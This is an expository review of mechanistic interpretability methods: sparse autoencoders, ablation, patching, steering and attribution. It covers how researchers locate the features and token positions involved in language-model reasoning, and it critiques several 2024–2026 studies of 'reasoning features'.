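# Features and token positions in mechanistic interpretability: locating what a language model computes and where in its reasoning

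## Features, token positions and the table they form together

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Researchers record the numbers inside the network while it runs, form a hypothesis about what some of them do, and then change those numbers to see whether the output changes as expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the aim as reverse engineering, which means turning a network's learned parameters into something like an algorithm that a person can read.

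Language models now do much of their reasoning in writing, and researchers who look inside them study which internal features take part and at which token positions the outcome becomes fixed. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that is active on few tokens and can often be given a meaning, such as "plural noun" or "California". A token is a word or a fragment of one, and its position is its place in the sequence that the model reads and writes. Researchers learn what the model is computing from the features and when it does so from the positions. They need both to correct faulty reasoning, because they have to choose what to change and where in the text to change it.

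### How a transformer writes one token at a time

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. The surrounding software picks a token according to these scores, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of runs, and so does a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer.

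Within a run, the model first turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position and passes it up through the layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the stream at one layer as a grid with *T* rows, one per token, and *d* columns. Each layer adds to this grid twice. Writing $x_t^l$ for the vector at position *t* and layer *l*, and leaving out the normalisation steps as the survey does:

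$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^l + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^l, \dots, x_t^l)$$

$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

The brackets show which vectors each component takes as input. The MLP ("multi-layer perceptron", also called the feed-forward block) takes only the vector at position *t*. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention takes the vectors at *t* and at all earlier positions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that MLP layers process information within a position and attention layers move it between positions.

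Each attention layer contains several heads. Each head computes a weight for every earlier position and copies a transformed version of the vectors there into the current position, in proportion to the weights. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A head can match the second "Aunt" with the first, copy the word that followed it, and so raise the score of "Sally" as the next word.

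Each block adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a researcher can subtract one contribution and leave the rest in place. Later tokens cannot change the vectors at earlier positions, because attention only uses the current and earlier positions. The model chooses each new token from the top-layer vector at the position just before it, so the features that led to a word are at earlier positions than the word itself.

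### From one vector to a list of features

A residual-stream vector mixes a lot of information, and its individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. Single neurons are not much easier to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to lipstick and to wild boars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

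A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. Anthropic's team trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized model. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x_t + b_i)$$

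Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$:

$$x_t = b + \sum_i f_i(t)\, d_i + \varepsilon_t$$

The last term is the error, the part that the features fail to reconstruct. Training jointly reduces this error and the total activity of the features, both averaged over many tokens.

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\varepsilon_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(t)\, \|d_i\|$$

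The second part of this loss produces the sparsity. With a larger λ, the network uses fewer features per token and its reconstruction is worse. Solinsky and Pakhomov instead get sparsity by keeping only the *k* largest activations at each position and setting the others to zero.

The notation $f_i(t)$ means the value of feature *i* at position *t*. Every feature has a value at every position in a text. Solinsky and Pakhomov include both the feature and the position in their notation. In the prompt "The man on the bench", they write 4:attn:429@2 for feature 429 of the attention output in layer 4, at position 2 (the word "on"), counting everything from zero.

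The largest of the three Sonnet dictionaries has about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. Researchers have since trained related dictionaries. Crosscoders share one dictionary across several layers or models, and cross-layer transcoders stand in for the model's MLP layers. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) presents features for whole reasoning steps.

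A dictionary is one of many possible ways to divide the vector into features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, for example, corresponds to eleven narrower features in the largest. The features also don't account for the whole vector. The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could fall in an error term that belongs to no feature. A feature's effect can also depend on the dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports tests of features tied to a single token in eight combinations of model and dictionary. Removing such a feature lowered the score of its token in all eight, but the paper classes the features of one dictionary family, LlamaScope, as locally redundant.

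### Ablation, patching, steering and attribution

A researcher needs an output to measure before saying that a feature has an effect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and takes the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Four techniques relate a component of the model to a number like this, written *m*.

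Ablation removes the component. For a feature at one position, the researcher sets $f_i(t)$ to zero, or to its average over a dataset, while the model runs, and records the change:

$$E(i,t) = m - m\big[f_i(t) \leftarrow 0\big]$$

A positive value means that the feature, from that position, was supporting the output.

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. A well-known version, which Zhang and colleagues describe, adds noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer completes the sentence with "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original vector at one layer and one position at a time. If restoring a vector brings back the answer "Seattle", that vector was carrying the fact.

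Steering adds a direction to the residual stream, or holds a feature at a chosen value, as the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering shows what a feature can do when its activation is raised, often in text where it would otherwise be inactive, so it gives weaker evidence about what the feature was doing without the intervention.

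Attribution is an estimate of the ablation effect, and a cheap one. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of *m* with respect to the residual stream at position *t*, that is, how much *m* would change for a tiny change in each number of the vector. Then

$$A(i,t) = f_i(t)\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$$

One backward pass through the model gives $g_t$ for every position, and so the attribution of every feature at every position. Exact ablation needs a separate run for each feature at each position. Attribution is only an approximation, because it treats the model as if it were linear. In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects. Marks and colleagues found that the simplest estimate of this kind was accurate in most of their small model but too low in the earliest layers, where averaging gradients over ten intermediate values worked better.

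### The table

For a given layer and output *m*, the effects of every feature from every position form a table with features as rows and positions as columns. Each cell is a feature-position pair.

Subject-verb agreement shows why the cell is the natural unit. Marks and colleagues use the test sentence "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". The same plural-noun feature should therefore determine the verb when it is active on the subject, but make no difference when it is active on the noun inside the relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov confirmed the effect on the subject in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. When they removed the plural features from the subject noun of sentences like "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs.

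Most studies do not report cells. Someone who works at the level of features wants one number per feature, and so adds up a row or otherwise condenses it. Someone who works at the level of positions wants one number per place in the text, which is a column total. Both are reasonable summaries, but even the two together do not determine the table. Suppose that feature 1 stands for planning and feature 2 for checking, that position 1 comes early in a trace and position 2 late, and that three models give these effects:

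| | Model A, early | Model A, late | Model B, early | Model B, late | Model C, early | Model C, late | Row total in each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (planning) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Feature 2 (checking) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Column total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In model A planning acts early and checking acts late, while in model B checking acts early and planning acts late. In model C both features act throughout. In all three models' tables, each row and each column adds up to 4. A study of features alone would therefore find both features equally important in every model, and a study of positions alone would find both positions equally important. Even together, the two studies could not distinguish the models, yet switching off early planning would work in A, have no effect in B and have half as much effect in C as in A.

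With two features and two positions, measuring one cell is enough to fill in the table, because the row and column totals then determine the other three. With *M* features and *N* positions, the totals leave (*M* − 1)(*N* − 1) cells free. For 100 features and 1,000 positions, that is 98,901 of the 100,000 cells.

### What researchers do to the rows and columns

Unlike the invented example, real tables include negative effects, so a total can hide the size of an effect as well as its position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They studied connections between model components, such as attention heads, rather than SAE features, but the arithmetic is the same. A connection that pushes the output up from one position and down from another can have a total near zero. A connection with one large effect can also rank below others that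 have small effects at many positions.

Both problems were measured in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, while repeating the same ranking on different samples of data changed only 3.9%. For the second problem, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

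The loss from cancellation is not always large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar check on a task with very short, repetitive prompts. Adding up signed scores cancelled 7–13% of the total attribution, and 64–74% of the attribution sat at the single position where the model makes its prediction. When most of the effect lies in one column, a row total is a fair guide to that column. A reasoning trace is thousands of tokens long and may not behave like a five-token prompt.

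One reason to add up the rows is that the question often does not require positions. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features in image generators, where a position is usually a patch of the picture. A typical graph in the paper starts with about 10,000 nodes, one for each feature at each position. The method merges the positions because "the question is usually which features participate, not where". The paper notes that the merged graph keeps the totals but can hide cancellations. The method also stores a map of where each feature was active.

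There is also a practical reason, which is that columns mostly cannot be compared across examples the way rows can. Feature 429 is the same feature in every text, but position 12 may be a verb in one sentence and a comma in the next. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate when all their prompts follow one template, and sum over positions otherwise. Haklay and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling stretches of text by their role, such as "subject", and treating each stretch as one position.

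A row can also be summarized by its maximum. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) write the activation of feature *i* at position *t* of text *x* as $f_i(x,t)$, then keep only the maximum over positions. This gives one number per feature and text, with no record of the position it came from.

Column totals are easier to get because they hardly require a dictionary. The attributions of all features at a position sum to $g_t \cdot (x_t - b - \varepsilon_t)$, which is the attribution of the whole vector apart from a constant and the error term. Much position-level work on reasoning doesn't use activations at all. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) replaces a sentence of a reasoning trace, lets the model continue from there many times, and gives the sentence one score based on how the final answers shift.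 Replacing a sentence changes every feature at its positions together, so the score is only loosely a column total.

Even with ablation, the total of several cells can differ from the effect of ablating them together. Suppose the model carries the same information at two positions and either copy is enough. Removing one copy changes nothing, so both cells are zero, but removing the feature from both positions at once would break the output. Cells add up exactly only where the model is linear or researchers have made it linear. Mazur and colleagues do this by holding the attention patterns and the set of active features fixed, and their sums are exact for the resulting simplified model.

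### Activity is not effect

A table of activations $f_i(t)$ looks much like a table of effects $E(i,t)$ and takes far less computation to fill in, but the two can differ a lot. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how strongly each feature favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, as one would hope. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method gave less clear results on some other prompts.

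The mismatch also appears within rows. In the same case studies, features were active on several tokens but had their effect from only some of them. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M influence the verb. A strong activation may have no effect because a later layer cancels it, as Zhang and colleagues note, or because no later component uses it.

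Information that is decodable from a model's activations may not be causally used. It is decodable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can read it off, and causally used if changing it there changes the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that deleting a probe's entire direction from the residual stream flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Deleting the 16 SAE features closest in direction to the probe flipped 6.8%. Deleting 16 features chosen for both their similarity to the probe and the output's sensitivity to them flipped 12.1%, and deleting random features had almost no effect. Similarity to the probe alone was therefore a poor guide to which features most affected the model's behaviour.

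### A place in the text and a moment in time

In a prompt, a position is only a place in the text, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass before it writes anything. In text that the model generates, each position also marks a point in time, because the model computed that position's column of vectors in a separate run and chose the next token from it. "Feature *i* at position *t*" then means something like "feature *i*, when the model had written this much".

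An intervention on a feature can affect the answer by two routes. If a researcher ablates a feature at position *t* and keeps the rest of the text fixed, the change can reach later positions only through attention. If the model generates the rest of the text itself, the change may also alter the next token, and everything after that follows from a different text. Bogdan and colleagues argue that methods built around a single run are too fine-grained for reasoning models because these models take their own output as input. A table of effects on the next token therefore differs from a table of effects on the final answer, even for the same features at the same positions.

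The second kind takes a great deal of computation to fill in. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens. With 300 active features per token, roughly the ceiling for the Sonnet dictionaries, a trace of that length has about 1.26 million active cells at a single layer. The inactive cells need no computation, because removing a feature that is already at zero has no effect. *AtP* (2024), a paper on faster attribution, gives this as an advantage of sparse dictionaries. But an active cell's effect on the final answer is a change in probabilities, and estimating it takes many rollouts, or sampled continuations. At 100 rollouts per cell, the number that Bogdan and colleagues used per sentence, one trace would need about 126 million rollouts.

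## Finding which features are involved in reasoning

A dictionary for a mid-sized language model has tens of thousands of features, and most of them have nothing to do with reasoning. Researchers usually narrow them down by running the model and its dictionary over two collections of text, one with worked-out reasoning and one without, and ranking the features by how much more active they are on the reasoning. They read the passages where the top features are most active and give each feature a label, such as "backtracking". Then they steer the model with a few of these features to see whether its reasoning gets longer or more accurate.

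Ma and colleagues describe a standard version of the ranking step. Their reasoning text comes from two datasets: s1K, which has hard mathematics problems with detailed traces, and General Inquiry, which has questions from many fields with written-out reasoning. Their other text comes from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They cut everything into pieces of 64 tokens and keep each feature's maximum activation in each piece. Then they compute an effect size for every feature, known as Cohen's *d*:

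$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,R} - \bar a_i^{\,NR}}{s_i}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's average maximum on reasoning text and on other text, and $s_i$ is the typical spread within the two groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is a large effect. In the main experiments, the 100 top-ranked features had an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

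So the comparison finds features that distinguish the two kinds of text, but the list depends heavily on the dataset. For the same model and layer, the top 100 features from s1K and the top 100 from General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32. A procedure that found general reasoning features should produce more overlap.

### ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, start from individual words. They studied a version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. They compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words that were much more frequent in the traces. After removing words that are common in books, they picked ten that signal hesitation or a change of course, words like "maybe" and "wait".

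Their score, ReasonScore, measures how much of a feature's activity falls near these ten words. Let $D_R$ be all tokens from two before such a word to three after it, $D_{\neg R}$ all other tokens, and $\mu(i, D)$ the average activation of feature *i* on a set of tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

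The first fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity near the reasoning words, and the second is its share everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ penalises features that respond to only one or two of the words:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log |R|} \sum_{r \in R} p_i(r) \log p_i(r)$$

*R* is the set of ten words, and $p_i(r)$ is the proportion of the feature's activity that falls near word *r*. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one. The paper sets α to 0.7, so if a feature's activity is split equally between two words, its first term is reduced to about 43% of its value.

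Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens and kept the top 0.3% of 65,536 features, about 200. They then examined each by hand and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

The choice of words limits which features can be found with the score. A feature that carries out a subtraction but is inactive near words like "maybe" gets a low score, however important it is. A feature that leads the model to reconsider can also get the same score as one that only detects the word "but".

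Steering is meant to show that the features affect the model's output. Galichin and colleagues added each feature's direction to the residual stream during generation, at twice its maximum activation. They first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, eight lowered it by up to four points, and the rest made little difference. They then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened the traces, on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the accuracy by majority vote over four answers and the average trace length in tokens for four of the features.

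| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

The paper's headline figures come from different features. Traces were 18.5% longer on AIME 2024 with feature 4395 and 20.5% longer on MATH-500 with feature 16778. Feature 61104 gave the largest gain in accuracy, 13.4 points on AIME 2024, but traces with it were slightly shorter than normal on all three benchmarks, so the gain didn't come from longer reasoning.

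The gains are also less certain than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 13.4 points is four problems. For the MATH-500 gains, the researchers had picked the features because they did well on MATH-500. A comparison with random steering would help. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Amplifying randomly chosen neurons raised that model's AIME 2024 score from 10.0% to 16.7%, a gain of two problems.

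The stronger evidence in Galichin and colleagues' paper comes from comparing models. They trained a dictionary on the original Llama model and ordinary text, then continued training it on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 features was present at the start, and only 4% were present after training on reasoning traces with the original model. When both the model and the text had changed, 51% to 60% were present, depending on the order of the changes. This counts against the idea that the features are simple word detectors, because the original model processed the same cue words and its dictionary developed almost none of these directions. The paper acknowledges that a similar feature could still have existed in the original model at a different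 angle.

### Moving features from one run to another

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used activation patching instead of steering. They gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with each problem in two formats. The chain-of-thought format puts three worked examples before the problem, and the plain format has only the problem. They recorded the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of the input, and turned it into features. Then they copied a set *S* of feature values from the chain-of-thought run into the plain run, left the other features unchanged, decoded the result into a vector, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer.

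In the larger model, copying two features raised the log probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 with one dictionary size and more than 3.2 with another. Copying more features reduced the gains to about 1.8 and 2.4. In the smaller model, copying features mostly lowered the log probability, by up to 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting creates useful internal features only in a sufficiently large model, though two models are too few to show how large it must be.

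Chen and colleagues chose the features whose activations differed most between the two runs. As a control, they also copied random sets of the same size, and in the larger model the random sets often did better. In the paper's example, the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Their explanation is that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. On this account, the top-ranked features are local peaks that leave out much of the supporting information, which a random sample is more likely to include.

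That may be right, but other explanations fit too. The features that differ most between the runs may be responding only to the three worked examples in one prompt. A large difference in activity need not mean a large effect, as the Kobe Bryant example showed. The random sets are also puzzling. According to the paper's setup section, they are drawn from the full dictionary. Because the dictionary is sparse, most of its features are zero in both runs, and swapping a few of those should change almost nothing. If it still produces a large gain, some of the gain may come from the decoding step, which replaces the original vector with the dictionary's reconstruction of it. Decoding without swapping any features would test this.

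Feature numbering could be another problem, because Chen and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the two formats. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* that features with the same number in independently trained dictionaries need not correspond. If each run went through its own dictionary, the swap would exchange unrelated features, and ranking features by difference would mean very little.

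Even on the most favourable reading, the experiment covers only one token position, before the model has written any reasoning. Chen and colleagues list this among their limitations. Their result is about how a prompt prepares the model to answer, and it does not show which features are involved during a chain of thought.

### Tests that try to prove the label wrong

Ma and colleagues ask whether the top features in such rankings should be called reasoning features. They set three conditions. The feature must be active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not become active merely because a text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

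They give a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Suppose that an activation vector during reasoning has two parts: a fixed cue of strength *a* along one direction, such as the presence of the word "wait", and a varied part of strength *b* spread evenly over *n* other directions. A sparse dictionary has to pay a penalty λ for each unit of activation. Even with a perfect dictionary, the best code reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large coefficient and mostly survives. The varied part consists of many small ones, and the expected share of its energy (squared length) that survives is at most

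$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

For example, suppose *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.5. The code then keeps 56% of the cue's energy regardless of *n*. It keeps at most 74% of the varied part's energy with 10 directions and at most 1.4% with 100. So if reasoning looks different every time and "wait" always looks the same, the dictionary will tend to contain a "wait" feature. Real reasoning is probably not spread evenly in all directions, and Ma and colleagues present the model only to motivate their experiments.

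The experiments cover 22 configurations, combinations of six models, several layers and the two datasets. Two of the configurations use a different ranking method. For each of the top 100 features in a configuration, the researchers listed the tokens on which it was most active. They inserted three of these tokens, or short phrases, into ordinary 64-token passages and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the text and kept the one with the largest effect.

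Inserting the tokens made between 45% and 90% of the features measurably more active in the 14 main configurations. The share was 43% in two of the additional configurations and 95–96% in the two with a different ranking method. These percentages include weak effects, with a *d* as low as 0.2. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects. Even in the least affected of these, layer 22 of Google's Gemma-3-12B on s1K, the inserted tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 seen on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 seen on reasoning text.

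Features in the older Gemma 2 models reacted much less, with an average effect between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 in the main configurations. The problem therefore varies considerably between models, or between the dictionaries trained for them.

Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. The average ranged from 0.40 to 0.71 across the main configurations, and 30% to 78% of features had more than half of their activation on those 30 tokens. Token concentration doesn't reliably predict how easily a few tokens activate a feature, since a feature can respond to many tokens and still need only one of them to activate. The configuration with the lowest average concentration, layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B on s1K, was one of the two most sensitive to inserted tokens, at 90%.

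For features that the inserted tokens did not activate, the researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini read the passages where a feature was most active, proposed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of test text. The first kind fitted the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning, and it counted as a counterexample if it brought the feature to at least half of its maximum activation. The second kind reworded a passage of reasoning, and it counted if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of the maximum. Gemini had ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

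One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on sentences in which a model plans its answer, but also on directions for tourists that began "To reach the ancient temple ruins" and told them to cross a jungle first. Another feature was active when a model worked out how many stickers Jane has left in wording such as "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers," but inactive when the reasoning was reworded to begin "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic." The researchers examined 248 features this way in the main configurations and 126 in the others, and none met their conditions for a reasoning feature.

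The same problem arises when good reasoning is compared with bad reasoning instead of web text. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward traces from reinforcement learning. A small subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly, but those features mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. 99% of the high-reward traces contained a boxed final answer, against 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward traces were much longer. A simple classifier that only counts words and phrases ranked a high-reward trace above a low-reward one 83% of the time in cross-validation and 75% of the time on held-out traces.

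### Can a cue-word feature still matter?

Ma and colleagues show that a feature's high rank is poor evidence for a label like "reasoning feature". The highly ranked features may still play a part in reasoning.

The tests by Ma and colleagues show what activates a feature, but its role in reasoning depends on its effects. Suppose that a feature is active whenever the text contains "wait", and that later layers use it to retrieve an earlier step and check it. The feature would fail the insertion test and still help the model correct itself. Even a feature that only makes the model more likely to write "wait" can affect the answer through the text that follows. Ma and colleagues accept that steering such a feature may cause more backtracking, but they argue that the model could already backtrack and that the feature contains no information about the reasoning itself. That is a good argument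 against calling it a reasoning feature, but a feature that reliably triggers backtracking is still useful to someone who wants to correct a model's reasoning.

Which texts count as counterexamples also depends on how one defines reasoning. Another feature was active on a text about packing china, in which the writer decides to wrap the plates separately and then lists the steps. Ma and colleagues class this as non-reasoning, but it is a plan, and researchers hope to find features for planning. Some of the rewordings have the opposite problem. "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" is closer to a description of a solution than to somebody working one out, so a feature that tracks working something out could reasonably be inactive on it.

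In the insertion and rewording tests, the model only reads text. Testing whether a feature contributes to solving a problem requires changing the feature while the model generates its answer. Ma and colleagues did this with three features of Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% when they steered each feature. On GPQA Diamond, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but a fall to 13.6% is large, and well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering may therefore have disrupted the model's output in general, which makes the result weak evidence for or against the features' involvement in reasoning.

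The tests also don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' dictionary for the DeepSeek model and found that inserted tokens activated 77% of the top features on s1K and 59% on General Inquiry. But they chose those features by Cohen's *d*, so the 46 features from ReasonScore may not be among them. They also say their results concern only single features with a single meaning, and that reasoning could still be spread over many features or mixed with cues in one.

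### Choosing features by their effect on the answer

If activity is a poor guide, researchers can rank features by their effect on the outcome. Li and colleagues do this with a method called Integrated Policy Gradient, which borrows from reinforcement learning. The model writes several traces for the same problem, and each receives a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage *A* of a trace is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A feature gets credit for making the tokens of above-average traces more likely:

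$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t) \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[ A \cdot \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \alpha f(t))}{\partial f_i(t)} \right] d\alpha$$

Here $a_t$ is the token written at position *t*, $s_t$ is the text before it, and π is the probability the model gives that token. The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. This is the earlier attribution formula, activation times gradient, with the correctness of the whole trace as the output.

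Setting the top features to zero in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while setting random features to zero lowered it only to 59.8%. Setting the top features to zero also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than with random features. Amplifying the top features raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 66.0%, compared with 64.0% for features chosen using the method of Galichin and colleagues and 63.2% for random neurons.

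Some of these features are most active on cue words, but such features can also matter for the result. One peaks on "Therefore" at the start of a concluding sentence, another on "first step", and a third on "the answer" in "Therefore, the answer is 14." Ma and colleagues treat phrases like these as surface cues, yet the three features belong to a group whose removal more than halves the model's accuracy.

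How these features matter is less clear. If its "the answer is" feature is ablated, a model might reason correctly but fail to state its answer, which the benchmark would count as an error. Nagilla and colleagues' experiment had the same completeness problem. Checking whether the intermediate steps also go wrong after the ablation would help show whether the features affect the reasoning or only the statement of the answer.

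Shi and colleagues objected to cue words because, they argued, features behind general reasoning ability should not depend on particular words. They compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a crosscoder so that both versions shared one dictionary. They took the problems that only the trained model solved from five sets of general-knowledge and science questions, and selected features that were more active in the trained model at the last token. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features passed the threshold on all five sets. Setting them to zero made the trained model fail on 14% to 46% of the problems it had solved. Setting them to a high value in the original model let it solve 21% to 38% of the problems it had failed.

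But these figures need a baseline, because the original model had got every problem wrong. Any disturbance that changed its answers could only improve its score, and on multiple-choice questions some of the new answers would be right by luck. Shi and colleagues also tested the features on two sets of questions they had not used for selection, and found effects in the same direction.

Both studies use interventions, so they offer better evidence of involvement than a ranking by activity does. They do not show that the features would pass the tests of Ma and colleagues, which depend on what activates a feature and not on what it affects. On present evidence, researchers can find groups of features that a model needs to solve problems, but have much weaker evidence of what any one of those features represents.

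### What one score per feature hides

All of these rankings give each feature a single number, and most compute it by combining values across positions. ReasonScore averages activations over positions near the ten words, Cohen's *d* uses the highest activation in a passage, and Integrated Policy Gradient adds up contributions over the whole trace. Suppose one feature is active on every "so" in a solution, 40 times, and adds 0.1 to the outcome each time. Another is active once, at the step where the model detects a sign error, and adds 4. Both get a total of 4. Their average activations over the same positions are also equal if the second feature's single activation is 40 times as strong as each of the first's. Taking the maximum gives the same score to a feature that peaks once at a decisive step and one that reaches that peak on every "so".

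The interventions have the same limitation, because the researchers mostly steer or ablate a feature throughout the generated text. If accuracy falls, they know that the feature was needed somewhere, but not where. The advantage in Li and colleagues' method doesn't locate this either, because each trace gets one reward, so a comma gets the same weight as the decisive token. Li and colleagues also divide each trace into tenths and plot when their features are active, and they find that different features peak at different stages. But these plots don't show where in the trace each feature affects the answer.

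## Finding which positions in a reasoning trace matter

To find where in a trace a model arrives at its answer, researchers can score positions in the text instead of studying features. They mostly score sentences, because a trace has too many tokens to test one by one and a paragraph often contains several steps. They may rewrite a sentence and see whether the final answers change, or track and block attention from later text to that sentence. They may also look for positions where the model's activations or probabilities are unusual, or stop the model partway and ask for its answer. These methods often identify different sentences as important, and much of the difference comes from how each method defines importance.

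### Rewriting a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They chose ten competition problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

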